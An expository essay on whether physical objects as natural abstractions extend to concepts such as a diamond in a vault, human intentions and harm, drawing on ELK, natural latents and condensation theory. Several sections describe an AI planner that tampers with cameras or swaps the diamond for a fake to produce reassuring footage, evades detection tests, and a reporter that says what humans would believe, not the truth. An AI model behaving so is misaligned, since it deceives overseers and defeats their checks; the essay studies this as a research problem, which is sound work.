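# Does the Case for Physical Objects as Natural Abstractions Extend to Diamonds in Vaults, Human Intentions and Harm?

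## The question and why alignment research asks it

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of this work assumes that an advanced system represents the same things as the people who built it, so that if a person's picture of the world contains a diamond, a plan or an injury, something inside the system corresponds to it. Many researchers find this easy to believe for ordinary physical objects, because such objects hold together and persist, and almost anything that learns to predict the world should predict better by keeping track of them. It is an open question whether the same reasoning covers the less tangible concepts that alignment plans depend on.

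### Ontologies and natural abstractions

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts and variables that a mind or model uses to represent the world. Two ontologies can represent the same situation quite differently. One might record what occupies each point in space, while another might have a single variable for a diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory.

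A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. For example, a gambler sees only the rolls of a loaded die, but a model can account for their pattern with a variable for the die's bias. Observations alone do not determine which latent variables a model should have, because two models can make identical predictions from entirely different internal quantities. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from it in *Natural Latents*, but point out that it seems less serious in practice than in principle, since people manage to communicate and separately trained neural networks appear to settle on similar internal representations.

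A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of learners would come to use. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that most everyday human concepts are natural abstractions. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explains the hypothesis in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The hypothesis rests on two ideas.

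One concerns the world. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, yet six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. A loose lid adds at most six more. Those few numbers contain nearly all the information about the bottle that is useful for predicting something far away, because noise wipes out other details, such as the jostling of individual molecules, before they get there. "Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or more generally separated by a long chain of intermediate causes.

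The other idea is that learners with very different internals should converge on the same summaries, because if only a little information about each thing travels far, any system that predicts or influences distant events has only that information to work with. This would explain why people have a concept for a water bottle but none for its left half, the puzzle that opens the 2025 essay *three kinds of ontological foundations*. The essay groups possible explanations into three kinds, based on what agents need if their concepts are to translate into one another's, on the structure of the environment, or on the structure that training tends to give a mind. The three might not agree. Nobody has yet shown that they do, and the essay treats their agreement as a goal for research.

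Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence is how fast children learn words. He roughly estimates that a child who had to choose by brute force among all the ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else would need two to the power of a million labelled examples. Children need only one or two, so they must start with some idea of what sort of thing a word can name. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions supply it. The arithmetic establishes that children have a strong head start, but not that a machine would share it, since all children have human brains. Wentworth also allows that some human concepts may not follow the natural boundaries, which is why the hypothesis covers most concepts and not all.

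Alignment researchers ask this question because people care about trees, windows and trousers, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. In Wentworth's more technical terms, the inputs to a person's values are variables in that person's model of the world, and the world consisted of quantum fields long before any human model included them. Anyone who wants to give an AI system a goal in human terms, or to check what it is doing in human terms, therefore has to find the counterparts of those variables in the system's own ontology. If the hypothesis is true, those counterparts should exist.

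### The vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story. An owner keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The building is too complicated for any person to operate, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, the predictor, learns from camera footage. It takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. Another part, the planner, searches for action sequences after which the predicted footage looks good to human judges, which in practice means that it still shows a diamond.

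The flaw is that the planner selects action sequences by the footage they produce. A sequence that stops a thief passes this test, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. When the sequence is long and technical, no human judge can tell which kind it is. The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues do not object to that as a precaution. But a sufficiently clever plan might defeat every camera, and they consider it dangerous for an owner to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it.

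The predictor's latent variables are a more promising source of information. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in these variables, and in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents as true, including what its sensors do not show.

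An obvious first attempt is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's latent variables and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Engineers would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is plain to see, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in hard ones. But this training could produce either of two reporters. One is the direct translator, which finds the latent variables that represent the diamond's location and converts them into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions.

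The direct translator computes a function *T*(*z*) of the predictor's latent variables *z*, and the human simulator computes a different function *H*(*v*, *a*) of the predicted footage *v* and the actions *a*. On every training case that people judge correctly, *T*(*z*) = *H*(*v*, *a*), so those cases give no reason to prefer one reporter to the other. The two differ only in cases that people cannot label correctly, and where people label such cases wrongly, *H* fits the labels better. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds. A direct translator can give different answers if the predictor's latent variables differ between them. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a search that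 accepts any mapping from the AI's model to the human one may well find the human simulator.

To build *T* deliberately, someone would have to know which parts of *z* stand for the diamond and for its being in the vault. This is ontology identification, the problem of finding, inside a system's own ontology, what corresponds to a given human concept. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. (Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" a little more narrowly, for the case in which the AI's model is a tidy probabilistic one, and they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK.)

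Christiano and colleagues consider several ways a predictor's ontology could fail to match a human one. One, which they find useful as an illustration but not likely, is that the predictor represents atoms where people represent solid bodies. Another is that it forecasts the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, with no variable for what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which a person would not recognise the predictor's internal quantities as abstractions at all. In 2021 they thought that large language models might work mostly with human concepts, but also that some of the models' processing might be quite alien. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a predictor is more likely to use human concepts, at least everyday ones.

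### The inference from objects

The hypothesis looks most secure for physical objects, which can tempt people to be as confident about everything else on the list. The inference from objects is the step from "physical objects are natural abstractions" to "the concepts alignment needs are natural abstractions too". The full argument is as follows.

1. A few variables carry nearly all the information about a physical object that bears on distant predictions.
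2. Where so short a summary exists, many different kinds of learner come to use it. Physical objects are therefore natural abstractions.
3. The concepts that alignment needs, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, what a person intends and what counts as harm, resemble physical objects in the respects that make premises 1 and 2 true.
4. Therefore those concepts are natural abstractions too.

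Theorems about gases or experiments with solid bodies can support the first two premises, but they cannot by themselves support the claim of resemblance, which needs a separate argument for each concept. The inference could also be a bad reason to believe the hypothesis even if the hypothesis is true, since harm might be a natural abstraction for reasons that have nothing to do with bottles and rocks.

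The conclusion is ambiguous as well, because people mean more and less demanding things when they call a concept natural for a model.

The least demanding condition is that the model can represent the concept, meaning that the correct answer is some function of the model's latent variables, whether or not the model ever computes that function. The ontology that records what occupies every point in space meets this condition for the question "where is the diamond?", because a simple loop over the points finds the answer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give a guarantee of roughly this kind, that one agent's latent variable is a function of another's.

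A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept by default, meaning that it computes the variable as a normal part of making predictions, and changing the variable would change the predictions. This reading is the closest to the definition of a natural abstraction, which is about what learners come to use.

The most demanding claim is that people can reliably distinguish the concept from its rivals. In the vault, the chief rival of "the diamond is there" is "a person watching will believe that the diamond is there". A capable predictor might use both, and both agree with every label that people can supply with confidence. If the owner trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal activity, the probe could learn the rival even though the network contains exactly the concept the owner has in mind. For a plan that relies on asking a model what is true,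 it is therefore not enough that the network contains the right concept.

### Three test concepts

The three concepts named in the premises stand at different distances from a plain object, and they make a convenient series of tests.

Of the three, the diamond in the vault is closest to an ordinary physical object. A diamond is a solid lump, and a handful of numbers specify its position, as they do for a water bottle. All the difficulty comes from the sensors, which may not show the diamond if, for example, someone puts a screen in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues chose the example partly because the facts are straightforward and concern the outside world, not what an AI is "trying" to do. They also count only unambiguous failures, in which a model gives a plainly wrong answer about a central case.

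The case for physical objects is harder to extend to human intentions, which have no shape or location and which other people have to infer from conduct. A thief and a courier may carry the same box through the same door at the same speed. Still, knowing which of them is the thief helps predict where the box goes next, so an intention, like a short summary of an object, is useful for prediction. But one can also imagine a predictor that forecasts society without any variable for individual preferences or beliefs. If such a system is possible, accurate prediction does not require a learner to represent people in terms of what they want and think.

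Harm is even further from the case of physical objects, because judging harm involves a comparison. Suppose a guard pulls a visitor out of the path of a falling steel door and breaks her wrist. He has harmed her compared with an afternoon in which nothing happened, but rescued her compared with what the door would have done. The physical facts are the same in both judgements. Only the baseline differs, which is the alternative course of events against which people judge an outcome to be harmful. If the choice of baseline depends on the people who judge, harm is a reflective concept, one whose boundary depends on facts about the mind that uses it as well as the environment.

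Alignment researchers disagree about whether the argument for physical objects extends to concepts like intention and harm. Defenders think the boundaries of these concepts lie in the environment, where any capable learner would find them. Critics think the boundaries depend too much on human needs, instincts and history for a different kind of mind to draw them in the same place.

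## What the theorems prove about physical objects, and on which assumptions

An exact version of the argument for physical objects makes it easier to judge whether the argument extends to intentions or harm. Wentworth and Lorell have developed the most complete one. Their theorems give the conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

### Two agents with the same predictions

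Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which usually lie in different places or at different times. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob with a possibly quite different one, Λᴮ. Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could in principle work out the value of Λᴬ.

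One condition that matters here is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent of each other given Λ:

*P*[*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ] = *P*[*X*₁ | Λ] · *P*[*X*₂ | Λ]

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because a gambler who knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones. If mediation is only approximate, its error *m* is the number of bits of information still shared by *X*₁ and *X*₂ given Λ. The independence has to hold under the agent's own model. In Wentworth and Lorell's online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the parts must also "actually" be independent and was told they need not be.

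The other condition, redundancy, requires each part alone to determine the latent, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The approximate version requires *H*(Λ | *Xⱼ*) ≤ *r* for each part *j*, where *H*(Λ | *Xⱼ*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about Λ once *Xⱼ* is known. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the latent is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the bicycle.

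A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because it can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas and, once it is known, one chunk provides no further information about a distant one.

The central theorem is that a latent which mediates determines every latent which is redundant. If Λ mediates with error *m* and Λ′ is redundant with error *r*, then

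*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *m* + 2*r*

The proof is short when both errors are zero. Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. An observer can still calculate Λ′ from either one alone, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Λ′ is fixed once Λ is. In the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell attach one copy of Λ′ to each part, and each copy adds its own redundancy error, which produces the factor of two.

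They give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent once it is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bit of uncertainty about the majority result.

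If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, so Bob's latent determines hers. They also prove the converse. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and anything else, or he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. A latent that is a function of every latent Bob might use must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating latents with guaranteed translations. The restriction to mediating latents is necessary because, as a reader pointed out in the discussion, a constant also has a guaranteed translation but contains no information.

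### Why a solid object qualifies

Suppose a chair stands at either the left or the right end of a stage, with equal probability. Let *X*₁ be a reading of where the seat is and *X*₂ a reading of where the backrest is. Either reading reveals the chair's position, because the parts of a rigid body move together. The position also explains why the readings agree, and any remaining errors in them are unrelated to each other. Bob might track every atom on the stage and have no variable for the chair. But if his variables account for the agreement between the two readings, they also determine where the chair is.

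This gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea that the world divides into separate objects. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey a strict constraint, *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), and are otherwise independent. Rigidity is such a constraint, and so is equal temperature in a gas. Three tosses of a biased coin obey no such constraint, because one toss gives little information about the bias, so the bias is not a natural latent over the tosses.

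The theorem supports the first premise of the inference from objects, that a few variables summarise an object. It gives less support to the second, that many different learners come to use the summary. Bob can satisfy the theorem by merely storing the reading of the seat, without ever computing the chair's position as a separate variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to compute natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a predictor that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input. Neither point is a theorem about neural networks. In the online discussion, one of the two warned that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to large language models is probably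 very confused about natural abstractions and about language.

### The numbers for a position and for an intention

The error terms make it possible to compare a chair with an intention. Suppose that one patch of the chair gives its position correctly 99% of the time. The position contains 1 bit, and after a look at one patch the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bit

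If Bob's latent mediates exactly, it can leave at most twice that, 0.16 bit, of the position unknown.

Suppose the man carrying a box out of a building is equally likely to be a thief or a courier, and any one of his actions, such as his choice of corridor, identifies his intention correctly 70% of the time. One action then leaves 0.88 bit of uncertainty about his intention. The theorem's limit is 1.76 bits, which is useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. A better proof would not help, because Bob can use the first action itself as his latent, and that leaves 0.88 bit unknown.

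But observers can usually judge a person by more than one action. Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many weak observations into a few large parts, because their error bound grows with the number of parts. For example, they would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. The same method works for intentions. If the man's actions are independent of one another given his intention, a batch of five leaves 0.55 bit of uncertainty and a batch of 25 leaves about 0.07 bit.

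| Variable (1 bit in total) | What counts as one part | Left uncertain by one part | Most that Bob's latent can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a chair | One patch, 99% accurate | 0.08 bit | 0.16 bit |
| Intention | One action, 70% accurate | 0.88 bit | No useful limit |
| Intention | Five such actions | 0.55 bit | No useful limit |
| Intention | 25 such actions | 0.07 bit | 0.14 bit |

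So in theory an intention can be as good a natural latent as a position. But the batches of actions have to meet conditions that patches of a chair meet easily. The theorem needs two separate batches of 25 actions, and the man must keep the same intention through all 50. The actions must also have nothing else in common. In practice, the same habits, training and physical limits shape all of a person's actions, so 25 of them may contain much less independent evidence than the calculation assumes. Even a well-identified pattern of behaviour can fit many different goals.

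### Where the assumptions weaken

The theorems assume that the agents make equal predictions. They tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the discussion that they do not always tolerate small differences between the agents' predictions. They say that another version of the theory does, one that builds on Solomonoff's theory of induction and measures information by the length of computer programs. One reader pointed out that if approximate agreement were enough, even an AI much more intelligent than people would need counterparts of human concepts wherever its predictions were only slightly better than theirs.

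People can predict the position of a chair in plain view about as well as anything could, so human and machine predictions should differ little there. People are much worse at predicting what a stranger will do next week. An AI that had studied the behavior of millions of people might do considerably better, and the more it outperformed people, the less we could conclude from the theorem about whether it shared their concept of an intention.

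The agents may also differ in what they can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, a latent variable for most scientists of the time but an observable one for Johann Galle, who had a telescope. This difference does not by itself defeat the theorem, because Alice and Bob need to agree only on *X*₁ and *X*₂, and either may observe other things too. Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell suggested a way to exploit this. If a human variable is redundant over some future observations, and an AI's latent mediates between those observations, then the AI could make the observations on its own, and people could in principle calculate the variable they care about from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. But the same reader noted that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. The reply accepted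 the suggestion, with the caveat that updates of this kind would probably run into the problem with unequal predictions.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, an assumption that Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. They can use "the seat" and "the backrest" as parts only if they have already picked out the chair. Fixed patches of a camera image work poorly as parts because most of them show the chair only when it stands in certain places. One alternative is to divide the world by time, which doesn't require the concept of a chair. If *X*₁ is the whole scene now and *X*₂ is the whole scene a minute later, either is enough to locate a chair that nobody has moved.

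Dividing the footage by time works less well for intentions. If there are several people in the building, an hour of footage mixes their actions, and someone has to sort them by person. Suppose that Alice does this, while Bob groups actions by the hour, so that each of his batches of 25 contains five actions from each of five people. One of Bob's batches then leaves 0.55 bit of uncertainty about any one person's intention, while one of Alice's leaves 0.07 bit. Alice's guarantee would still hold if Bob's latents made her batches independent of each other, but latents that explain why one hour in the building resembles the next need not do that.

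Mediation requires Bob's latents to explain the entire connection between the parts. If they leave 0.3 bit unexplained, the limit for two batches of 25 actions rises from 0.14 to 0.44 bit, nearly half of what there was to know. Objects add a related complication, because parts such as a seat and a backrest share colour and lighting as well as position. The mediator between them is therefore a joint summary, and someone still has to separate the position from it. The position does not have to mediate on its own, though. It only has to be redundant, provided that Bob's latents mediate.

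Finally, redundancy is a strict condition, because each part must determine the latent almost completely. Earlier work by Wentworth and Lorell used looser, "stochastic" natural latents, which gave less satisfying guarantees. When they released the paper, they believed they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does, so the stricter definition would lose no generality. They have since reported a fatal flaw in that proof. The problem is open again, and nobody yet knows how many cases covered by the looser theory fall outside the new one.

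### Dogs, atoms and combinations

The best-known difficulty with redundancy concerns everyday kinds of thing. In an online discussion of natural latents, a reader objected that no single atom of a dog is enough to identify it as part of a dog, since an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. The information is synergistic, meaning it lies in the combination of parts rather than in any one of them. Larger pieces are more informative, and a fragment of DNA would be enough. But the reader also imagined a precisely built nanomachine in which every atom has a function. One of its arms might be in the same position whether the machine was mining or travelling, so no small piece would be enough to determine what the machine was doing.

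Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. But he thinks it is too weak to require only that the latent remain recoverable when any single part is missing, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom removed. He would prefer an intermediate condition, such as requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog.

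The obvious way to formalize that fails, because a message can be encoded across many variables so that any 2% of them are enough to recover it but no single one reveals anything about it. Such codes need individual variables that hold enormous amounts of information, so Wentworth suggested that limiting the size of each variable might make the idea work. He described this as a problem under current study and did not claim to have a proof.

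The objection matters little for the position of a rigid body, because anyone who knows a chair's shape can locate the whole chair from a splinter. It is more serious for the kind of thing an object is, and potentially most serious for intentions. A man who buys rope, rents a van and learns the night guard's hours has done three innocent things that suggest a burglary only when taken together. Batches help with weak evidence that accumulates, but they do not help with evidence like this unless each batch happens to include the whole combination.

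### Different senses and different goals

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob share some observations. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when two minds arrive at the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike in ways such as this. He imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second will not form the concept of blue, although both look at the same world.

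Harwood uses a simple game to make a similar argument about constraints and goals. A program reads a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and can change their colours. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it can have a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. The concepts "top half" and "bottom half" are useful only to a program under pressure to be short. If the game instead rewards white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square, Harwood expects a short program to use "rim" and "middle". Defenders could restrict the hypothesis to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, but he says it would then come dangerously close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

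The longest defence in the discussion of his essay keeps only one of these restrictions, a shared environment. Humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but they developed concepts of all three once they were capable enough. On this view, different senses only raise the level of ability that convergence requires. Differences in goals should not matter either, as long as the goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the system acquires them. The defender would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if general-purpose systems with different goals ended up with different concepts. Each environment is supposed to offer a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker or more specialised agents use different subsets of it. The defender argues that a system could reason correctly without these abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but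 only with exponentially more computation or data.

Another participant pointed to deaf-blind people, who use the same concepts as everyone else, and mentioned Tadoma, a method of following speech by touch. This is good evidence that two minds can share concepts without having the same senses. It is weaker evidence about alien minds, because deaf-blind people have human brains and human teachers. Shared history also matters in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which defines concepts relative to an agent's total experience. In its theory, communicating a concept takes far less information when both sides have had similar experience and have already abstracted it in similar ways.

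A third reply, and the most relevant to human intentions, is that if the two players in Harwood's game shared one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. Similarly, an AI that lives among people has a practical reason to model what they want. Harwood anticipates something like this when he discusses honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find flowers. People understand these dances, but only after researchers deliberately studied them for years, and he does not count that as natural convergence.

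Harwood's objection affects some concepts more than others. A person can see a chair or bump into it in the dark, and its position explains both kinds of evidence. The concept of blue depends much more on having the right detector. Goals matter more for a concept such as harm, which is partly about what someone values, than for the position of a heavy object, which gets in the way of almost any plan. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes shared observations, so it cannot settle the dispute.

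### Condensation, a rival theory

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, reaches a similar result by a different route. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The arrangement is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, a visitor with questions about both subjects would make the clerk fetch the same material twice. Giving differential equations their own notebook avoids this. Ordinary data compression packs everything into one dense block, but here a small part of the store is enough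 to answer a typical question, which Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) calls local relevance.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables. Each one has a scope, the set of given variables that it helps to explain. For any set of given variables, the score is the total entropy of all latents whose scopes overlap that set, where each latent counts only for what it adds to the latents with wider scopes. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the set. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is perfect.

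In a small example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options in that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Any two of the words together contain 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. If every word has its own entry and the topic has none, answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits, because both entries include the topic. With a separate topic entry shared by all three words, it requires exactly 3 bits.

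Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any scope, the latents at or above that scope in one model are a function of the corresponding latents in the other. He also has a version for imperfect condensations. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is the special case in which one latent covers all the given variables. Condensation can also deal with concepts that come in levels, as everyday concepts often do (dogs are a kind of mammal, and mammals a kind of animal). In Gillen and Chiang's example, 36 points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share.

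But the rival theory has some of the same weaknesses. In a perfect condensation, each given variable within a latent's scope must be enough to determine that latent, which is the redundancy condition again. Demski notes that some data do not allow even an approximately perfect condensation. He attributes this to negative interaction information, which arises when variables provide more information together than separately, as with the dog and its atoms. The theory also leaves out how much computation is needed, and the reply to Harwood, about reasoning correctly with little computation, depends on that.

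Condensation also requires agreement on the parts. According to Demski, Eisenstat speaks of "given" rather than "observable" variables because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Kirchner ran into this problem when he computed scores for features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, one extraction method closed 86% of the gap between the raw data's score and the ideal score. On random passages from the web, no method found anything worth sharing, which Kirchner suspects was because he had used positions in the text as the parts. He did not test whether two good condensations agree, which is the claim that bears on natural abstractions.

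Eisenstat has since tried to loosen the conditions. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes "almost perfect" condensation, in which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough share of the given variables in its scope. This is close to the intermediate condition that Wentworth wants for dogs. If the scopes in both models differ enough from one another, the latents should match one to one. Without that requirement, a small set of latents in one model determines each latent in the other, which is a looser translation. Eisenstat says he can prove such theorems, but he has so far described them only informally, and his main worked example is an artificial one about dice. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026), a talk published in September 2026, still offers the theory as a suggested explanation for agreement between minds that researchers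 have so far only observed.

He also doubts that ordinary visual scenes meet even the relaxed conditions. For example, one latent might describe the rough shape of a tree and another one of its branches. The theory can keep the two latents separate only if the tree's shape can be recovered without the area around the branch, but an observer who can't see that area may get the shape slightly wrong. The missing area hardly matters when the tree is much larger than the branch, but when their sizes are closer, two good models of the same scene may divide it differently, so that each variable in one corresponds to several in the other.

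## The diamond in the vault: an object the camera may not show

The diamond should be the easiest of the three test concepts. But the case for physical objects applies much less well when the footage may be false, which is when the vault's owner most needs to know whether the diamond is there.

### What the frames have in common

Wentworth has sketched how a search for natural abstractions might find the predictor's representation of the diamond. He wrote this before the theorems about natural latents reached their current form, and he presented it as a method that nobody could yet carry out.

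The sketch treats the predictor as a probability distribution, *P*[Observations | Actions], over the footage that would follow a given sequence of actions. The abstractions are summaries implicit in those predictions, regardless of what the network computes internally. The frames, *X*₁, …, *Xₙ*, are correlated because the same stone and walls appear in all of them. The theory provides a much smaller summary, *F*(*X*), such that most frames are approximately independent given *F*(*X*). The summary includes a scratch that is visible throughout the film but omits a speck that appears only in frames 192 and 193, because the speck is uninformative about the other frames.

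Part of the summary describes how the diamond looks. If you black out the diamond in most of the frames, you can fill the gaps fairly well from a frame that still shows it, because its shape and optical properties stay the same. The summary also includes its position and orientation at each moment. Once you know these and the lighting, you can predict the pixels for each small piece of the stone more or less separately. You can also estimate the diamond's position at any moment from its positions at the previous two. The same rule holds for every run of three frames, so an observer can learn it from many different runs.

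So far the diamond is no harder to track than the chair.

### A flaw that disappears

Suppose a plan places a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a picture of a diamond. Wentworth uses small imperfections to tell the real diamond from the pictured one. If the early frames show a tiny chip in the real stone, later frames of the same stone should show it too. A diamond without the chip in the later frames is a different natural abstraction, even if it looks consistent from one frame to the next. The predictor's distribution indicates a switch when a chip might appear in the early frames but would not change the predictions for the later ones.

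To illustrate what this test measures, suppose a stone has a 50% chance of being chipped before the film starts, and each frame has a 99% chance of correctly indicating whether it is. The readings from an early frame and a late frame of the same stone then share 0.86 bit of information. If the late frames show a stock photograph instead, the readings share no information.

But if the screen plays a recording of the real diamond, the recording includes the chip, and the readings share 0.86 bit again. Wentworth claims only that the test catches imperfect simulations. In practice, "perfect" may not be a very high standard, since the copy has to match only what the camera can resolve. The planner makes the problem worse because it selects plans by their footage. If the owner rejects plans that fail the chip test, the search will move on to plans whose fakes have the right chips.

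The test can also raise a false alarm, for example if a guard polishes away the chip but leaves the diamond where it is. The test tracks continuity of appearance, which is an excellent guide to the identity of ordinary objects, largely because nobody is trying to mislead us.

### Behind the screen

Even a test that detected every screen would not locate the real diamond. Wentworth considers this the fundamental barrier. An efficient predictor might never compute what happens out of view, because it only has to predict what the screen will show, and that may not depend on whether the diamond is still behind it.

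He suggests using the dynamics. If the predictor's abstractions include the way objects move, someone could take the diamond's last visible position and calculate its motion from there, even though the predictor never does so. This is easy if the diamond sits undisturbed on a pedestal but much harder if a thief is in the room, because the laws of motion for rigid bodies do not determine whether the thief will pick it up. The calculation then also needs a model of what people do, which the case for physical objects does not supply.

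Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem guarantees a translation only for redundant variables. Once the screen is up, the later frames may contain no information about the diamond, so "the diamond is there now" is not redundant over the footage. A predictor could get every frame right and still have no latent variables from which anyone could work out whether the diamond is there.

Later clues would change this, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of a robber who puts up a fake screen that rips after he has gone. To predict what the camera will show through the tear, the predictor has to work out what happened to the diamond. A learner therefore has more reason to keep track of hidden objects if they often come back into view, as most probably do in ordinary life. But a planner that selects for reassuring footage will favour plans in which the screen never rips.

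The owner could instead ask about the camera. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people could find out whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, they could reject every plan where it doesn't, without understanding how the trick works. The predictor is also more likely to represent the tampering than to track the diamond, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. But the case for physical objects applies less well to tampering, which is much less like an object than a diamond is. It can be a screen, a line of altered software or a mirror, and these have no shape or location in common.

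### One summary for everything

Apart from the amount of computation required, the largest open problem Wentworth listed was that *F*(*X*) is a single summary. It mixes the wall, the lighting, the diamond's shape and its position at each moment, and nothing in it is labelled "diamond". Counting the possible values of *F* is a poor way to detect a second diamond, because a fake that could be in 16 positions multiplies the number of values by 16, and so does a new lamp with 16 settings.

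Wentworth hoped to separate the parts by resampling, which repeatedly redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others. Redrawing a pixel erases any information found only in that pixel. Information shared by many pixels lasts much longer, because each pixel's new value depends on the others, though in practice it also fades eventually. Redrawing the pixels that show the diamond more often than the rest should make information about the diamond fade faster than information about the wall, and this difference in speed might separate the two. He had not worked out the mathematics, and thought the step might require yet another definition of natural abstractions.

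Later work has made some progress with other methods. The natural latents theorem lets someone test one candidate variable without first separating everything else, but it does not generate candidates.

Condensation comes closer to what Wentworth wanted, because it gives each latent variable a scope. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the list of which latents bear on which observations to a library's card catalogue. The scopes would differ usefully in the vault, where the diamond's shape affects frames throughout the film, its position at noon affects only the noon frame, and the lighting affects the wall as well as the stone. But the theory starts from a fixed list of given variables, and a moving diamond appears in different pixels at different times. Eisenstat's doubts about ordinary visual scenes apply here too. The published theory still has no worked-out procedure for finding a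 trained video predictor's variable for the diamond.

### Why training may still select the wrong reporter

Suppose someone solves all of these problems and the predictor has a clean variable *D* for whether the diamond is in the vault. It may also have a variable *L* for whether a person watching the footage would conclude that the diamond is there. In an online discussion of natural latents, a reader raised the general form of this worry, which is that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is probably one too, and anyone looking for the first will have to separate it from every possible combination of the two. The theory cannot do this alone, because it treats variables with the same information as equivalent, and the pair (*D*, *L*) contains exactly the same information as *L* together with whether *D* and *L* agree.

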